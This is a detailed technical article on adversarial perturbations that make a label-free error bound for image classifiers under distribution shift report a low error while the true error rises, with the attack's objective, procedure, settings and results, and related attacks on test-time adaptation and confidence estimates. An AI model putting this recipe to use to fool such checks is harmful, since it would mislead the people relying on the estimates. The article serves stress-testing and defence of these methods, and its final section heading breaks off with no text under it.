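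Gradient training may still favour the better minimisers. Suppose the critic assigns probability 0.6 to the model's class and 0.3 and 0.1 to the other two. On a target image, the complement loss raises the other classes' logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the runner-up's logit rises three times as fast as the third class's. The averaged-logit loss raises both equally, and the even-spread loss raises the less likely class twice as fast. A critic that starts out agreeing with the model therefore tends to concentrate its remaining probability on one rival under the complement loss, as disagreement requires. This gives a reason to expect good results but does not guarantee them, because a linear critic cannot adjust its logits for each image independently.

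The same restriction limits the usefulness of any proof of Bayes consistency, which applies to a search over all functions. A stronger property, H-consistency, concerns the best critic within a chosen class. Marchant and colleagues set it aside because existing results cover simple classes, such as linear models, but not deep networks. But the critic that produces the error bound is a linear layer on top of a frozen network, so a result for linear critics would be more relevant to the bound.

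### What happened on natural shifts

The experiments count actual disagreements, so their results do not depend on Theorem 6. Marchant and colleagues compared the complement loss with the averaged-logit loss on 130 pairs of a shift and a trained model, from the 11 datasets of the 2023 study. Every critic was a linear layer on the model's logits. The true maximum is unknown, so they compared each discrepancy with the larger of the two that the losses found.

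The complement loss reached the larger value in almost 80% of the 130 cases, with a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Many of the cases share a dataset or a training method, so they are not independent and the p-value makes the result look more certain than it is, but the direction is still clear. The complement loss also brought the violation rate closer to the chosen δ over most of the range.

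The complement loss also reduced violations among models with domain-adversarial training, which had been a problem for the original bound, from 13 with the averaged-logit loss to 6. Poor critic training therefore caused some of the original failures, but perhaps not all. A critic with a discrepancy of Δ can be used to classify examples as source or target with an accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2, so a discrepancy of 50 points would mean 75% accuracy. Domain-adversarial training suppresses such classifiers, and no choice of loss can produce a large discrepancy if no linear critic has one.

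In the 2023 comparison by Rosenfeld and Garg, by contrast, the averaged-logit loss gave a larger average discrepancy than the complement loss, both on the data used to train the critics (p = 0.024) and on held-out data (p = 0.009). The complement loss came fairly close on average, apparently because it reached very high values on some shifts. The 2023 study compared averages and the 2025 study mainly counted wins, but that alone does not explain why the complement loss had the lower average in 2023 yet won four times out of five in 2025. Numerical details may have contributed. Marchant and colleagues computed their losses in logarithmic form to avoid rounding problems, and −ln(1 − pₕ) is sensitive to rounding when pₕ is close to 1, as it is when a critic starts out agreeing confidently with the model.

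A larger discrepancy also loosens the error bound. Marchant and colleagues report bounds for 17 pairs of source and target data without any attack, as a baseline for their adversarial experiment. The complement loss gave a vacuous bound of 100% for 7 of these pairs, compared with 3 for the averaged-logit loss. For CIFAR-100 photographs with mild motion blur, the true target error was 35.5%, while the bound was 100% with the complement loss and 93.5% with the averaged-logit loss. If the original critic already had a larger discrepancy than the true labels, a better search only makes the bound looser.

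The complement loss does not always give the safer bound, either. On Entity13, where the target contains different kinds of objects from the same broad classes, the true target error was 46.5%. The complement loss gave a bound of 44.2%, which was too low, while the averaged-logit loss gave 48.4%.

An analyst can use any critic as long as they fix it before measuring its discrepancy, so Rosenfeld and Garg suggest training critics with both losses when there are enough held-out data. The analyst uses one part of those data to pick the critic with the larger discrepancy and the other part to measure that discrepancy. This procedure would have avoided the violation on Entity13 if the selection data had ranked the two critics correctly. It does not require either loss to be consistent, but it gives the looser bound wherever the complement loss finds more disagreement.

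### Ignoring disagreement where source and target overlap

Mishra and Liu consider much of the extra disagreement unwanted where source and target images overlap. When r is close to 1, agreeing and disagreeing with the model give almost the same discrepancy, so training is unstable and can produce a critic that disagrees more than necessary. Marchant and colleagues suggest that inconsistent losses may explain this instability. A consistent loss would make the critic switch between agreeing and disagreeing at the right point, but the two choices would still be almost equally good near that point.

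The overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD) removes these images from the calculation. Mishra and Liu define the overlap as the set of images whose density exceeds some threshold in both distributions. The ordinary discrepancy is the sum of one part inside the overlap and another part outside it, and ODD keeps only the outside part. Their bound is

errₜ(h) ≤ êrrₛ(h) + (discrepancy outside the overlap) + sampling term

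It needs two assumptions. Outside the overlap, the critic's discrepancy must be at least as large as that of the true labels. The share of all target images that lie inside the overlap and that the model gets wrong must also be no larger than the same share for source images. In simulations on randomly generated data, the difference between these shares stayed close to zero.

The second assumption can fail slightly even under a pure covariate shift. Suppose the model errs on a tenth of the images in the earlier group, which makes up 8% of the source and 10% of the target. Those mistakes add 0.8 points to the source error and 1.0 to the target error, so the assumption fails by 0.2 points if this group is the whole overlap. A critic that disagrees on the entire group would add 2 points to the discrepancy. Leaving out the overlap therefore lowers the discrepancy by far more than the model's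 actual mistakes there contribute, as long as the model is accurate on that group.

Image densities are hard to estimate, so in practice Mishra and Liu train a domain classifier to tell source images from target images. They multiply each target image's disagreement loss by the domain classifier's estimated probability that the image is from the target domain. They use the averaged-logit loss for disagreement and ordinary cross-entropy for agreement.

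This weighting lowers the source-to-target ratio, r, at which the critic should switch between agreeing and disagreeing. Given equal numbers of source and target images, an ideal domain classifier would assign "target" a probability of 1/(1 + r), which is 0.56 for the group above. Multiplying by this probability reduces the group's weight in the target from 10% to 5.6%, below its 8% in the source, so agreement becomes the better choice. Even if training could count disagreements exactly, the weighting would lower the switching ratio from 1 to 0.62. With the averaged-logit loss and 10 classes, without the factor of 1/ln 2, the ratio would fall from 0.56 to 0.40.

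ODD therefore moves the critic further from the largest disagreement, while Marchant and colleagues move it closer. Mishra and Liu acknowledge that ODD gives no theoretical improvement for a given critic. The improvement comes from training a less pessimistic critic, and they reported lower average error but also lower coverage across the benchmarks. This may suit someone who wants an accurate estimate on ordinary shifts, but it is riskier against an attacker. An attacker could alter target images so that the domain classifier classifies them as source images, and training would then put less weight on disagreement where the model had been made to fail.

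## How does the attack on the bound work?

The attack by Marchant and colleagues alters target images so that the model makes more mistakes, which raises the true target error, while the critic disagrees with the model less often, which lowers the error bound. The analyst uses the target images both to train the critic and to measure its disagreement, so the attacker has to account for how altering the images changes the critic.

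### What the attacker minimises

Written out in full, the bound is

bound = errₛ(h) + Dₜ(h, c) − Dₛ(h, c) + sampling term

The attacker minimises this bound minus the true target error, errₜ(h), and any value below zero is a violation. The attacker cannot touch the source images and does not change the number of target images, so the source error and the sampling term stay the same. Marchant and colleagues drop Dₛ(h, c) as well, which leaves

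Dₜ(h, c) − errₜ(h)

The objective is the share of target images on which the critic disagrees with the model, minus the share the model gets wrong. In the running example, the critic disagreed on 28% of target images and the true target error was 25%, so the objective starts at +3 points. The dropped terms total 10.4 points (a source error of 10, minus a source disagreement of 3, plus a sampling term of 3.4). The attacker must therefore push the objective below −10.4 points to violate the bound.

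Dₛ(h, c) is constant only while the critic is fixed. Training the critic on altered target images may also change how often it disagrees with the model on the source. More disagreement there would lower the bound and help the attacker, but the simplified objective ignores this effect, so the attack may be somewhat weaker than it could be.

A toy case with ten target images shows how the count works. It sets the source error and the source disagreement both at 5% and leaves out the sampling term. The two rates cancel, so the bound equals the share of target images on which the critic disagrees with the model. At first, the model is wrong about one image and the critic disagrees with it on three. The attacker then alters images 2 to 5, and the critic trains again. An image scores +1 if the critic disagrees with the model and −1 if the model is wrong, so an image that meets both conditions scores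 0.

| Images | Before the attack | Score of each | After the attack | Score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model wrong, critic disagrees | 0 | Model wrong, critic disagrees | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | Model right, critic disagrees | +1 | Model wrong, critic agrees | −1 |
| 4 and 5 | Model right, critic agrees | 0 | Model wrong, critic agrees | −1 |
| 6 to 10 | Model right, critic agrees | 0 | Model right, critic agrees | 0 |

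Before the attack, the true error is 10% and the bound is 5 + 30 − 5 = 30%, so the bound is valid. Afterwards, the true error is 50% and the bound is 5 + 10 − 5 = 10%, which is 40 points too low. The total score falls from +2 to −4.

Flipping the four predictions alone would not have broken the bound. If the critic had disagreed with the model on all five mistakes, the bound would have risen to 50%, which is the true error. An image helps the attacker most when the model misclassifies it and the critic makes the same mistake.

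### Why the critic agrees with the new mistakes

A logit critic's only input is the list of logits that the model computes from the image, and the perturbation changes those logits. Suppose the classes are dog, cat and fox, and a photograph of a dog gives logits of 4, 3 and 0. After the perturbation, the logits are 1, 6 and 0, and the model predicts a cat. If a source photograph of a real cat also has logits of 1, 6 and 0, any logit critic must give the same output for both photographs, so a critic that agrees with the model about the real cat must also agree with it about the altered dog.

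Disagreeing on such logits raises the discrepancy only if they are more common in the target than in the source. If they make up 20% of the source and 15% of the target, disagreeing on all of them would lower the discrepancy by 5 points, so the critic should agree instead. A model is usually accurate and confident on source images, so when the attacker pushes a target image to a confident wrong answer, the image's logits are likely to resemble those of many source images.

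Pushing too many images into the same wrong class can raise the bound. If so many altered images looked like cats to the model that these logits made up 30% of the target, a critic could gain 10 points by disagreeing on all of them. The attacker can avoid this by spreading the mistakes over several wrong classes. Gradient steps probably do so to some extent by default, because the easiest wrong class to reach differs from image to image.

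In the most extreme case, the altered target images would have the same distribution of logits as the source images. The critic would then disagree with the model equally often on both, so its discrepancy would be zero and the bound would fall to the source error plus the sampling term, no matter how many mistakes the model made.

The true labelling function, y\*, still labels the picture a dog because that is what it shows. Each prediction that the attacker flips from right to wrong therefore increases the discrepancy between y\* and the model, but it need not increase the discrepancy between the critic and the model. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound assumes that the critic's discrepancy is the larger of the two, and the attack makes that assumption false.

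A feature critic might be harder to attack than a logit critic because it uses several hundred features instead of ten or so logits, which gives altered images more ways to differ from source images. But the perturbation also changes the features, because the same frozen layers compute them. Marchant and colleagues ran their attack only against logit critics.

Earlier work found that small perturbations easily change whether two networks agree. *Agree to Disagree* considers a way to train classifiers to differ without a separate set of unfamiliar images. For each training point, it uses PGD to search nearby for a point where two classifiers disagree. This worked for points in a plane but not for deep networks on complex inputs, because a small perturbation that maximises their disagreement is nearly always easy to find. The attack on the bound needs agreement instead. The model and the critic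 share every layer except the critic's own, which makes this easier because a single perturbation changes the outputs of both.

### Turning the objective into something with a gradient

Gradient methods cannot minimise the attacker's objective directly, because both of its terms are zero-one counts. The critic creates a second difficulty. It is trained on target images, so changing an image changes the critic, and an exact gradient would have to account for that effect through every step of the critic's training.

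Marchant and colleagues deal with the counts by replacing them with surrogate losses. The attacker minimises

A = −(average disagreement loss between critic and model) − (average cross-entropy of the model against the true labels)

Both terms have a minus sign because the attacker wants both losses to be large. A high disagreement loss means the critic agrees with the model, and a high cross-entropy means the model assigns low probability to the correct answer.

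The paper's description is ambiguous about the second sign. It says to replace the true error with minus the cross-entropy, but the true error already has a minus sign in the objective. If substituted literally, the two minus signs would cancel, and the attack would make the model more accurate. The paper also says that this term should encourage disagreement between the model and the true labels, which only the version above does.

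A few hypothetical probabilities show how much the sign matters. The examples use the complement loss, −ln(1 − pₕ), where pₕ is the probability that the critic gives to the model's predicted class.

| State of the image | Model's probability for the true class | pₕ | A | A with the literal sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, model right, critic agrees | 0.90 | 0.60 | −1.02 | −0.81 |
| Model just wrong, critic disagrees | 0.45 | 0.30 | −1.16 | +0.44 |
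| Model confidently wrong, critic agrees | 0.02 | 0.95 | −6.91 | +0.92 |

With the signs as intended, the attacker gains very little by pushing the image just across the decision boundary, and a great deal by causing a confident mistake that the critic shares. If the sign is taken literally, the unaltered image has the lowest value of the three, so the attacker would have no reason to change it.

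The disagreement loss needs one more adjustment. It normally takes the model's predicted class as a fixed label, but here the prediction changes with the image, and a label has no gradient. The attack therefore gives the loss a list of probabilities instead, which it obtains with a method called Gumbel-softmax. If the model gives class j the probability pⱼ, the method computes

qⱼ = exp((ln pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / (sum of the same expression over all classes)

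Here gⱼ = −ln(−ln uⱼ), where uⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each class. When the temperature τ, a positive number, is small, one qⱼ is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, so the list behaves almost like a label. Class j has the largest value with probability exactly pⱼ. For a model with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the first class has the largest value in 67% of draws. Because the formula is smooth, the gradient can pass through it to the model's probabilities and then to the pixels.

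The draws add some noise. In that example, about a third of them replace the model's predicted class with another. The noise fades as the model becomes more confident, which the cross-entropy term eventually pushes it to do.

### The procedure

Marchant and colleagues alternate between updating the images and updating the critic, to avoid computing gradients through the critic's training. The attacker alters a share f of the target images, both among those used to train the critic and among those used to measure its disagreement.

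1. Hold the critic fixed, and take one PGD step that lowers A on the selected measuring images.
2. Do the same for the selected training images.
3. Train the critic for a few more epochs on the source images and the partly altered training images. An epoch is one pass through the data.
4. Return to the first step, and stop after a set number of rounds.

While the critic is fixed, A is an average over separate images, and the best change to one image does not depend on the others. The attacker can therefore process the images in batches to save memory. A set of 10,000 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 6 gigabytes at four bytes per value, not counting the memory needed for gradients.

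The critic never trains on the measuring images, even after the attacker alters them, so the sampling argument behind the bound stays largely intact. Once the critic is trained, each altered measuring image depends only on its own original, its label and the random draws. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the altered images much as it did to the originals, apart from small departures such as choosing the best of several critics. A large violation of the bound is therefore hard to blame on an unlucky sample and indicates that the assumption about the critic has failed.

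The experiments used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Perturbation budget, ε | 4/255 |
| Step size | 8/255 |
| Rounds | 20 |
| Attack fraction, f | 12.5%, 25% or 50%, with 0% for comparison |
| Critic training | 5 epochs per round, 100 in total |
| Critics | 30 linear layers on the logits, from random starting points, with the best one kept |
| Disagreement loss during the attack | Complement loss |

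The 100 epochs match the usual length of critic training in this method, but the images keep changing during the attack, so the critic trains on their final versions for only the last 5 epochs. An analyst who received the finished images would train a critic on them for all 100 epochs and might find more disagreement, which would raise the bound. Marchant and colleagues do not say whether they trained a fresh critic on the finished images before computing the bound for the complement loss.

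They also report bounds for the averaged-logit and even-spread losses on images from the same attack. The attacker tuned those images against a critic trained with the complement loss, so these results show how well the attack transfers to other critics. An attack designed for one of the other losses might lower that loss's bound further.

### A step twice as large as the budget

The step size is unusual, because attackers generally choose a step smaller than the budget so that they can adjust each pixel gradually. If every step uses only the sign of the gradient, a step of 8 with a budget of 4 moves each pixel to the edge of its allowed range unless its gradient is exactly zero. For example, if a pixel's original value is 100, the first step moves it to 108 or 92, and the projection returns it to 104 or 96. From 104, a step down leads to 96, while a step up leads to 112 and the projection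 returns it to 104.

As a formula, with x₀ for the original image, each round gives

xₜ₊₁ = x₀ − ε · sign(∇ₓA(xₜ))

The previous position matters only because the attacker computes the gradient there. Each round is in effect a new one-step attack with an updated gradient and critic. This can work well, because a model that responds roughly linearly to small changes is most vulnerable at the edges of the range. But if the best value for a pixel lies inside the range, the pixel may keep jumping from one edge to the other, and the last round may produce a worse result for the attacker than an earlier one.

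This analysis depends on the steps being signed, but Marchant and colleagues mention only "a gradient descent step". Without the sign, each step would move a pixel by 8/255 times its gradient. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the gradient would have to average 0.025 in a constant direction for 20 steps to use up the budget. That is very steep for one pixel out of 150,528, and averaging the loss over a batch would divide every gradient by the number of images in it. Unsigned steps would therefore probably leave most of the budget unused. Signed steps are more likely for this reason, and because their size is commonly stated in pixel levels, but the paper does not confirm that they were used.

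### What the attacker has to know

The attack assumes an unusually well-informed attacker, who needs all of the following:

- The model's weights, because the gradient passes through the whole network.
- The correct labels of the images to alter. Someone who took the photographs may well know what they show. An attacker without labels could treat the model's own predictions as correct. In the running example, this would be right for 75% of the images. On the rest, pushing the model away from its prediction might accidentally correct a mistake.
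- The evaluation procedure, including the kind of critic and the way the analyst trains it. Otherwise the attacker could not tell which changes would leave the critic in agreement with the model.
- Source images, or a good substitute for them, to train a copy of the critic. Their labels are unnecessary, because the critic learns to agree with the model's predictions and the source error is a constant.
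- The target images that the attacker leaves alone, at least roughly, since the critic trains on those too.

The attacker must also be able to change the images before the analyst trains the critic. Someone who supplies some of the images could do this, but might not know the weights or have the other images. Someone inside the organisation could have access to both. Marchant and colleagues present the experiment as a stress test of the bound and do not claim that such an attacker is common.

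### Altered images can affect untouched ones

In the attack on the bound, the model stays fixed, so altering one image cannot change the prediction for another. Test-time adaptation removes this protection, because the model adjusts to each batch of unlabelled target images before making its predictions, often by recalculating the averages and variances that its internal layers use to rescale their values. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, exploited this by adding malicious images to a batch. With 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 corrupted ImageNet photographs, they made the model give a chosen untouched image a label of their choice in at least 92.8% of trials, for all six adaptation methods they tested. In another version of the attack, 20 malicious images raised the error on all the untouched images from 47.8% to 79.0% for the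 simplest method. The malicious images could contain any valid pixel values, so these figures are not comparable with those for an attack limited to changes of 4/255. When changes were limited to 8/255, the attack on a chosen image needed 32 malicious images to succeed almost every time.

In both attacks, the attacker chooses images and a training step then responds to them. Wu and colleagues recalculate the averages and variances in every round, so their gradient includes the effect of a malicious image on the rest of the batch. They usually skip the weight updates that some adaptation methods also make, and found that this worked about as well as including them. Skipping them also means the attacker does not need to know which adaptation method the victim uses. The attacker needs the model's parameters and the other images in the batch, but no training data.

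The error bound has a similar weak point in the critic, which trains on altered and untouched target images together. An altered training image can therefore change the critic's output on an untouched measuring image, and so change the bound. The attack by Marchant and colleagues does not aim for this effect. It updates each training image as if the critic were fixed, so the gradient does not include the image's later influence on the critic. An attacker who could estimate that influence might design training images that make the critic worse at finding disagreement on all images, including unaltered ones.

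### What a failed attack leaves open

A violation found by this attack is convincing even though the search relies on approximations. After the search, anyone with the labels can compute the bound and the true target error by counting actual disagreements and mistakes, without the surrogate losses. The only assumption is that the perturbations left the correct labels unchanged.

As with PGD in general, a failed attack rules out very little. The search might have missed a harmful perturbation because the surrogate losses steered it away or because the steps were too large. Smaller steps, several random starting points or a gradient that includes the critic's training could all succeed where this version fails. Wu and colleagues warn of the same danger. Their shortcut leaves out the weight updates, so testing a defence on methods that make those updates "could give a false sense of robustness".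 They therefore test most defences on the method without them.

Published evaluations can fail because of simple bugs. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, examined a defence accepted at a leading security conference and found a bug in the code that tested it. Changing one line broke the defence and reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

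## How far did the attack separate the true error from the bound?

When Marchant and colleagues altered half of the target images, the true target error rose above the original error bound in 10 of 17 cases, by as much as 25 percentage points. Without the attack, the error stayed within the bound in all 17. With critics trained using the complement loss, the error exceeded the bound only five times, but those bounds were much looser before the attack.

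### The datasets and models

The experiment uses eight of the 11 datasets from the 2023 study, plus iWildCam, a collection of wildlife-camera photographs. Marchant and colleagues left out two datasets whose shifts in image style resemble those in OfficeHome. They also left out the tissue slides, because the three disagreement losses are the same when there are only two classes. Some datasets have more than one target, so there are 17 source-target pairs.

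The original models and data splits were unavailable, so the researchers trained new models by empirical risk minimisation, the ordinary method of minimising average loss on labelled source data, without using target images. They therefore did not test the attack on models with domain-adversarial training, for which the bound was already less reliable.

For each pair, they computed the bounds from logit critics without an attack and with attack fractions of 12.5%, 25% and 50%. The published figures use the same altered images for all three losses.

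### CIFAR-10.1 at four attack fractions

Other researchers collected CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs in the same 10 classes as CIFAR-10, by closely following the original procedure. The natural shift is mild, and the model misclassified only 9.3% of the new photographs. In the table, the margin is the bound minus the true error, in percentage points, so a negative margin is a violation.

| Attack fraction | True error | Averaged-logit bound | Margin | Complement bound | Margin |
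|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% | 19.4% | +10.1 | 28.7% | +19.4 |
| 12.5% | 15.1% | 21.4% | +6.3 | 28.5% | +13.4 |
| 25% | 21.9% | 18.7% | −3.2 | 24.1% | +2.2 |
| 50% | 35.7% | 20.2% | −15.5 | 28.5% | −7.2 |

Among the tested fractions, the original method's averaged-logit bound first fails when the attacker alters 25% of the images, and the complement bound first fails at 50%. If the margin between the true error and each bound changes steadily between tested fractions, the error passes the averaged-logit bound at about 21% and the complement bound at about 31%.

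The true error nearly quadrupled, while both bounds ended close to where they started. An analyst using the original method would have seen the bound move from 19.4% to 20.2%, with no sign that anything had changed. The critic's discrepancy fell from 16.9 to 15.4 points under the complement loss and stayed near 7 or 8 points under the averaged-logit loss. It would have risen by about 26 points if the critic had disagreed with the model on every new mistake.

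The small fluctuations in the bounds are partly noise. The source error and the sampling term added up to 11.8 points in the runs at 0% and 25%, but about 13 points in the other two. The attack affects neither term, so something else must have differed between the runs, perhaps the way the data were split. The higher total accounts for most of the rise in the averaged-logit bound at 12.5%.

### How many altered images the model got wrong

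The true errors give a rough estimate of how often the attack turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. The model initially classifies 907 of 1,000 CIFAR-10.1 photographs correctly. If the attacker alters a random 500, the model had classified about 454 of them correctly beforehand. Mistakes rise from 93 to 357, an increase of 264, so the attack flipped about 58% of those 454 predictions.

The same calculation gives 93% for FMoW, a set of satellite images whose source data are from 2002–12 and whose target data, in this case, are from 2013–15. The model's error there rose from 41.5% to 68.6%. The share was also 93% for Entity30, whose target contains new kinds of objects from 30 broad classes, but only 44% for the wildlife photographs.

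These estimates assume that the attacker chose the images at random and never corrected a mistake. Marchant and colleagues do not say how they chose the images. If they had altered only images that the model got right, the shares would be 53% for CIFAR-10.1 and 54% for FMoW, so the large difference between the two datasets depends on assuming random selection. If the attack corrected some mistakes, it must have flipped more correct predictions than these figures suggest.

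The errors rise roughly in proportion to the attack fraction. On CIFAR-10.1, the increases were 5.8, 12.6 and 26.4 points, which implies flip rates of 51%, 56% and 58%. The attack was therefore about as effective per image when it altered many images as when it altered few.

A flip rate of 58% is low for an undefended network. Ordinary PGD with the same budget usually makes such networks misclassify nearly every CIFAR-10 image. If this attack had flipped every correct prediction among the altered half, the true error would have reached 54.7% instead of 35.7%. Keeping the critic in agreement may have weakened the attack, or the unusually large step size may have made the search less effective. In either case, a better-tuned attack could probably widen the gap between the true error and the bound.

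### Where the bound held and where it failed

The other datasets show how much the outcome depends on the margin before the attack.

| Target | Quantity | 0% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, 2013–15 | True error | 41.5% | 48.0% | 55.2% | 68.6% |
| | Averaged-logit bound | 71.2% | 66.8% | 66.4% | 67.2% |
| | Complement bound | 88.3% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 90.7% |
| Entity13 | True error | 46.5% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 69.7% |
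| | Averaged-logit bound | 48.4% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 44.9% |
| | Complement bound | 44.2% | 44.6% | 42.8% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-100, spatter | True error | 30.0% | 35.2% | 40.4% | 50.7% |
| | Averaged-logit bound | 84.2% | 83.7% | 82.6% | 85.6% |
| | Complement bound | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OfficeHome, clip art | True error | 61.9% | 63.6% | 67.0% | 73.0% |
| | Averaged-logit bound | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
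| | Complement bound | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who alters a share f of the images at random can add about f times the model's accuracy to its error, because only correct predictions can become new mistakes. For the satellite images, that is 29.3 points when half the images are altered. The complement bound started 46.8 points above the true error, so it would have had to fall by at least 17.5 points for the true error to exceed it, but it rose by 2.4 points. The averaged-logit bound started 29.7 points above the true error. The true error rose by 27.1 points and the bound fell by 4.0, so the true error ended 1.4 points above the bound.

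On Entity13, the complement bound was already 2.3 points below the true error before the attack. The averaged-logit bound held by 1.9 points, but it failed once the attacker altered an eighth of the images. When the attacker altered half of them, the complement bound was 22.7 points too low and the averaged-logit bound was 24.8 points too low. This is the largest separation in the experiment, although the attack added only about 20 of the complement bound's 22.7 points.

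The complement bound was 100% at every attack fraction for 7 of the 17 pairs: the three CIFAR-100 targets, the three OfficeHome targets and the wildlife photographs. A bound of 100% is vacuous, so it held for these pairs regardless of the true error. In several of these cases, the attack could have reduced the critic's disagreement by much more than it did without changing the reported bound. For the OfficeHome clip art, the complement critic's discrepancy was 95.5 points before the attack, and the other terms added 22.6. These sum to 118.1%, but the bound is capped at 100%, so the discrepancy would have had to fall by about 18 points before the bound changed.

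The number of classes may explain part of this pattern. A logit critic for K classes has K(K + 1) parameters, which is 110 for CIFAR-10 and 10,100 for CIFAR-100, so with many classes it has far more ways to disagree. All the datasets with a vacuous complement bound have at least 65 classes, and the five violations of that bound at an attack fraction of 50% all occurred on datasets with 30 or fewer. But these datasets also differ in image size, amount of data and kind of shift, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of classes.

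### Violations across all the pairs

The table counts the violations among the 17 pairs for each loss.

| Loss used to train the critic | 0% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged-logit | 0 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Complement | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Even-spread | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 |

Marchant and colleagues' loss had the fewest violations at attack fractions of 25% and 50%, though they write that it did at every fraction. At 12.5%, the complement and averaged-logit losses tied, and without an attack the complement loss had one violation while the averaged-logit loss had none.

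The complement loss looks safer than it is because its bound was vacuous on 7 of the 17 pairs and so could not fail there. When the attacker altered half the images, the complement bound failed on 5 of the other 10 pairs. The averaged-logit bound failed on all 10, so the complement loss still has an advantage on these pairs.

At an attack fraction of 25%, the six violations of the averaged-logit bound range from 0.7 points, on photographs with simulated frost, to 14.7 points, on Entity13. Each pair was run only once, so the smallest could disappear in a repeat. At 50%, the violations of 15.5 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 24.8 points on Entity13 are much larger than the run-to-run differences of about one point in the source error and sampling term.

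### Is a higher bound a better one?

Marchant and colleagues judged the losses mainly by which one produces the largest discrepancy. The complement loss ranked first in 87.5% of cases without an attack and in 100% at an attack fraction of 50%. They also used a one-sided signed-rank test to compare it with the better of the other two losses in each case. The p-value was 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ without an attack and below 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ at every nonzero attack fraction.

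The tests on attacked data must cover more than the 17 pairs, because 17 pairs cannot give a p-value below 1/2¹⁷, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. A value below 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ requires at least 31 cases. The tests probably include attacks tuned against the other losses, whose results for individual pairs are not published. If so, the ranking would be based on a broader set of attacks than the violation counts are, although cases that share models and photographs are not independent.

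The ranking is a good measure of how well each loss trains the critic, but users also need the bound to be low enough to be informative. Before any attack, the true error averaged 38.7% over the 17 pairs. The averaged-logit bound averaged 71.1%, about 32 points above the true error, and the complement bound averaged 80.1%, another 9 points higher.

Adding 9 points to every averaged-logit bound, up to a maximum of 100%, would have given about the same protection as the complement loss. The padded bound would have had no violations at 0% or 12.5%, one at 25% and no more than five at 50%, though two of its bounds at 50% would have held by only 0.3 points. The complement loss had one, one, two and five violations at the same four levels. It measures the largest discrepancy more accurately, but in this experiment its protection against the attack is hard to distinguish from the effect of a general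 safety margin.

Some of the extra caution was also added where it was less needed. Before the attack, the complement bound was 30 points higher than the averaged-logit bound on the frosted photographs, where the original bound already had a margin of almost 10 points. On Entity13, where the original margin was smallest, the complement bound was lower than the averaged-logit bound.

Mishra and Liu instead lowered the bound. It lost some coverage on natural shifts, but the resulting errors were small. When their bound failed and the original held, theirs was too low by 2.5 points on average. When both held, the average gap between the bound and the true error fell from 16.1 points to 12.3. Marchant and colleagues did not test Mishra and Liu's version under attack.

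Rosenfeld and Garg also accepted a smaller bound when they chose logit critics over feature critics, because they considered using the full set of features unnecessarily conservative. How high a bound should be depends on how harmful a false alarm would be and how likely tampering is, and neither can be determined from the size of the discrepancy.

### Limits of the experiment

Each pair was run only once, so individual results have no error bars. The total counts are more reliable than any single margin, but they come from only nine datasets, and several pairs share a model.

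The experiment also does not compare the attack with an ordinary one that raises the true error and ignores the critic. An ordinary attack might produce much the same gap, since confident mistakes often have logits that the critic agrees with. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the violations depend on deliberately keeping the critic in agreement. Testing random noise of the same size would show how much of the damage requires gradients.

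The attack was tuned against the complement loss, so the comparison favors the other losses. The complement loss's advantage over the averaged-logit loss is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of attack.

Marchant and colleagues tested only one perturbation budget, 4/255, so their results do not show how small the changes can get before the violations disappear. They also never altered more than half of the images. If the attacker altered every satellite image and the flip rate stayed at 93%, the true error would reach about 96%, above the complement bound of 90.7% measured with half of them altered. But the bound might also rise, because altering every image could give the critic more ways to tell target images from source images.

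All the models were image classifiers trained without any defence against perturbations. The results may not carry over to text or tabular data, where an attacker cannot change every input value by a small amount, or to models trained for robustness, which should be harder to push into confident mistakes.

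## Do other label-free error estimates fail on perturbed inputs?

Instead of a critic, most label-free estimates use the model's confidence, a second model trained in the ordinary way, or a copy of the model retrained on its own predictions. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, tested all of these on images perturbed by PGD. With the largest perturbations, the model misclassified every image, but the retraining estimate of its error was 28.1% and the confidence estimates were below zero.

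### Estimates based on confidence

Let cᵢ be the model's confidence on target image i, and n the number of target images. The simplest estimate is one minus the average confidence:

error ≈ 1 − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

Difference of confidences starts from the source error and adds the drop in average confidence between source and target. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, state it in terms of accuracy, which for the error gives

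error ≈ errₛ(h) + Cₛ − Cₜ

where Cₛ and Cₜ are the average confidences on source and target. If a model is overconfident by the same amount on both, the two excesses cancel.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), with its threshold t fitted to the source error, gives

error ≈ share of target images with cᵢ < t

Garg and colleagues also tried replacing the confidence with the negative entropy, the sum of pⱼ ln pⱼ over all classes. It reaches its maximum of zero when one class has all the probability.

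Suppose a model has confidences of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55 on five labelled source images and misclassifies one of them. The source error is 20%, so one of the five confidences must lie below the threshold, and t = 0.70 satisfies this. The image below the threshold need not be the misclassified one, because the rule matches only the totals. On five target images, the confidences are 0.96, 0.88, 0.75, 0.62 and 0.50. Two are below 0.70, so ATC estimates an error of 40%. Suppose the true error is also 40%, and an attacker then makes the model misclassify all five target images with a confidence of 0.99.

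| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One minus average confidence | 25.8% | 1.0% |
| Difference of confidences | 29.4% | 4.6% |
| ATC | 40% | 0% |
| True error | 40% | 100% |

Each image adds to these estimates separately, so an attacker can alter one image at a time without knowing the others. If half the images in a larger set of this kind were altered, ATC's error estimate would fall from 40% to about 20%, while the true error would rise to about 70%.

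### Agreement and retraining

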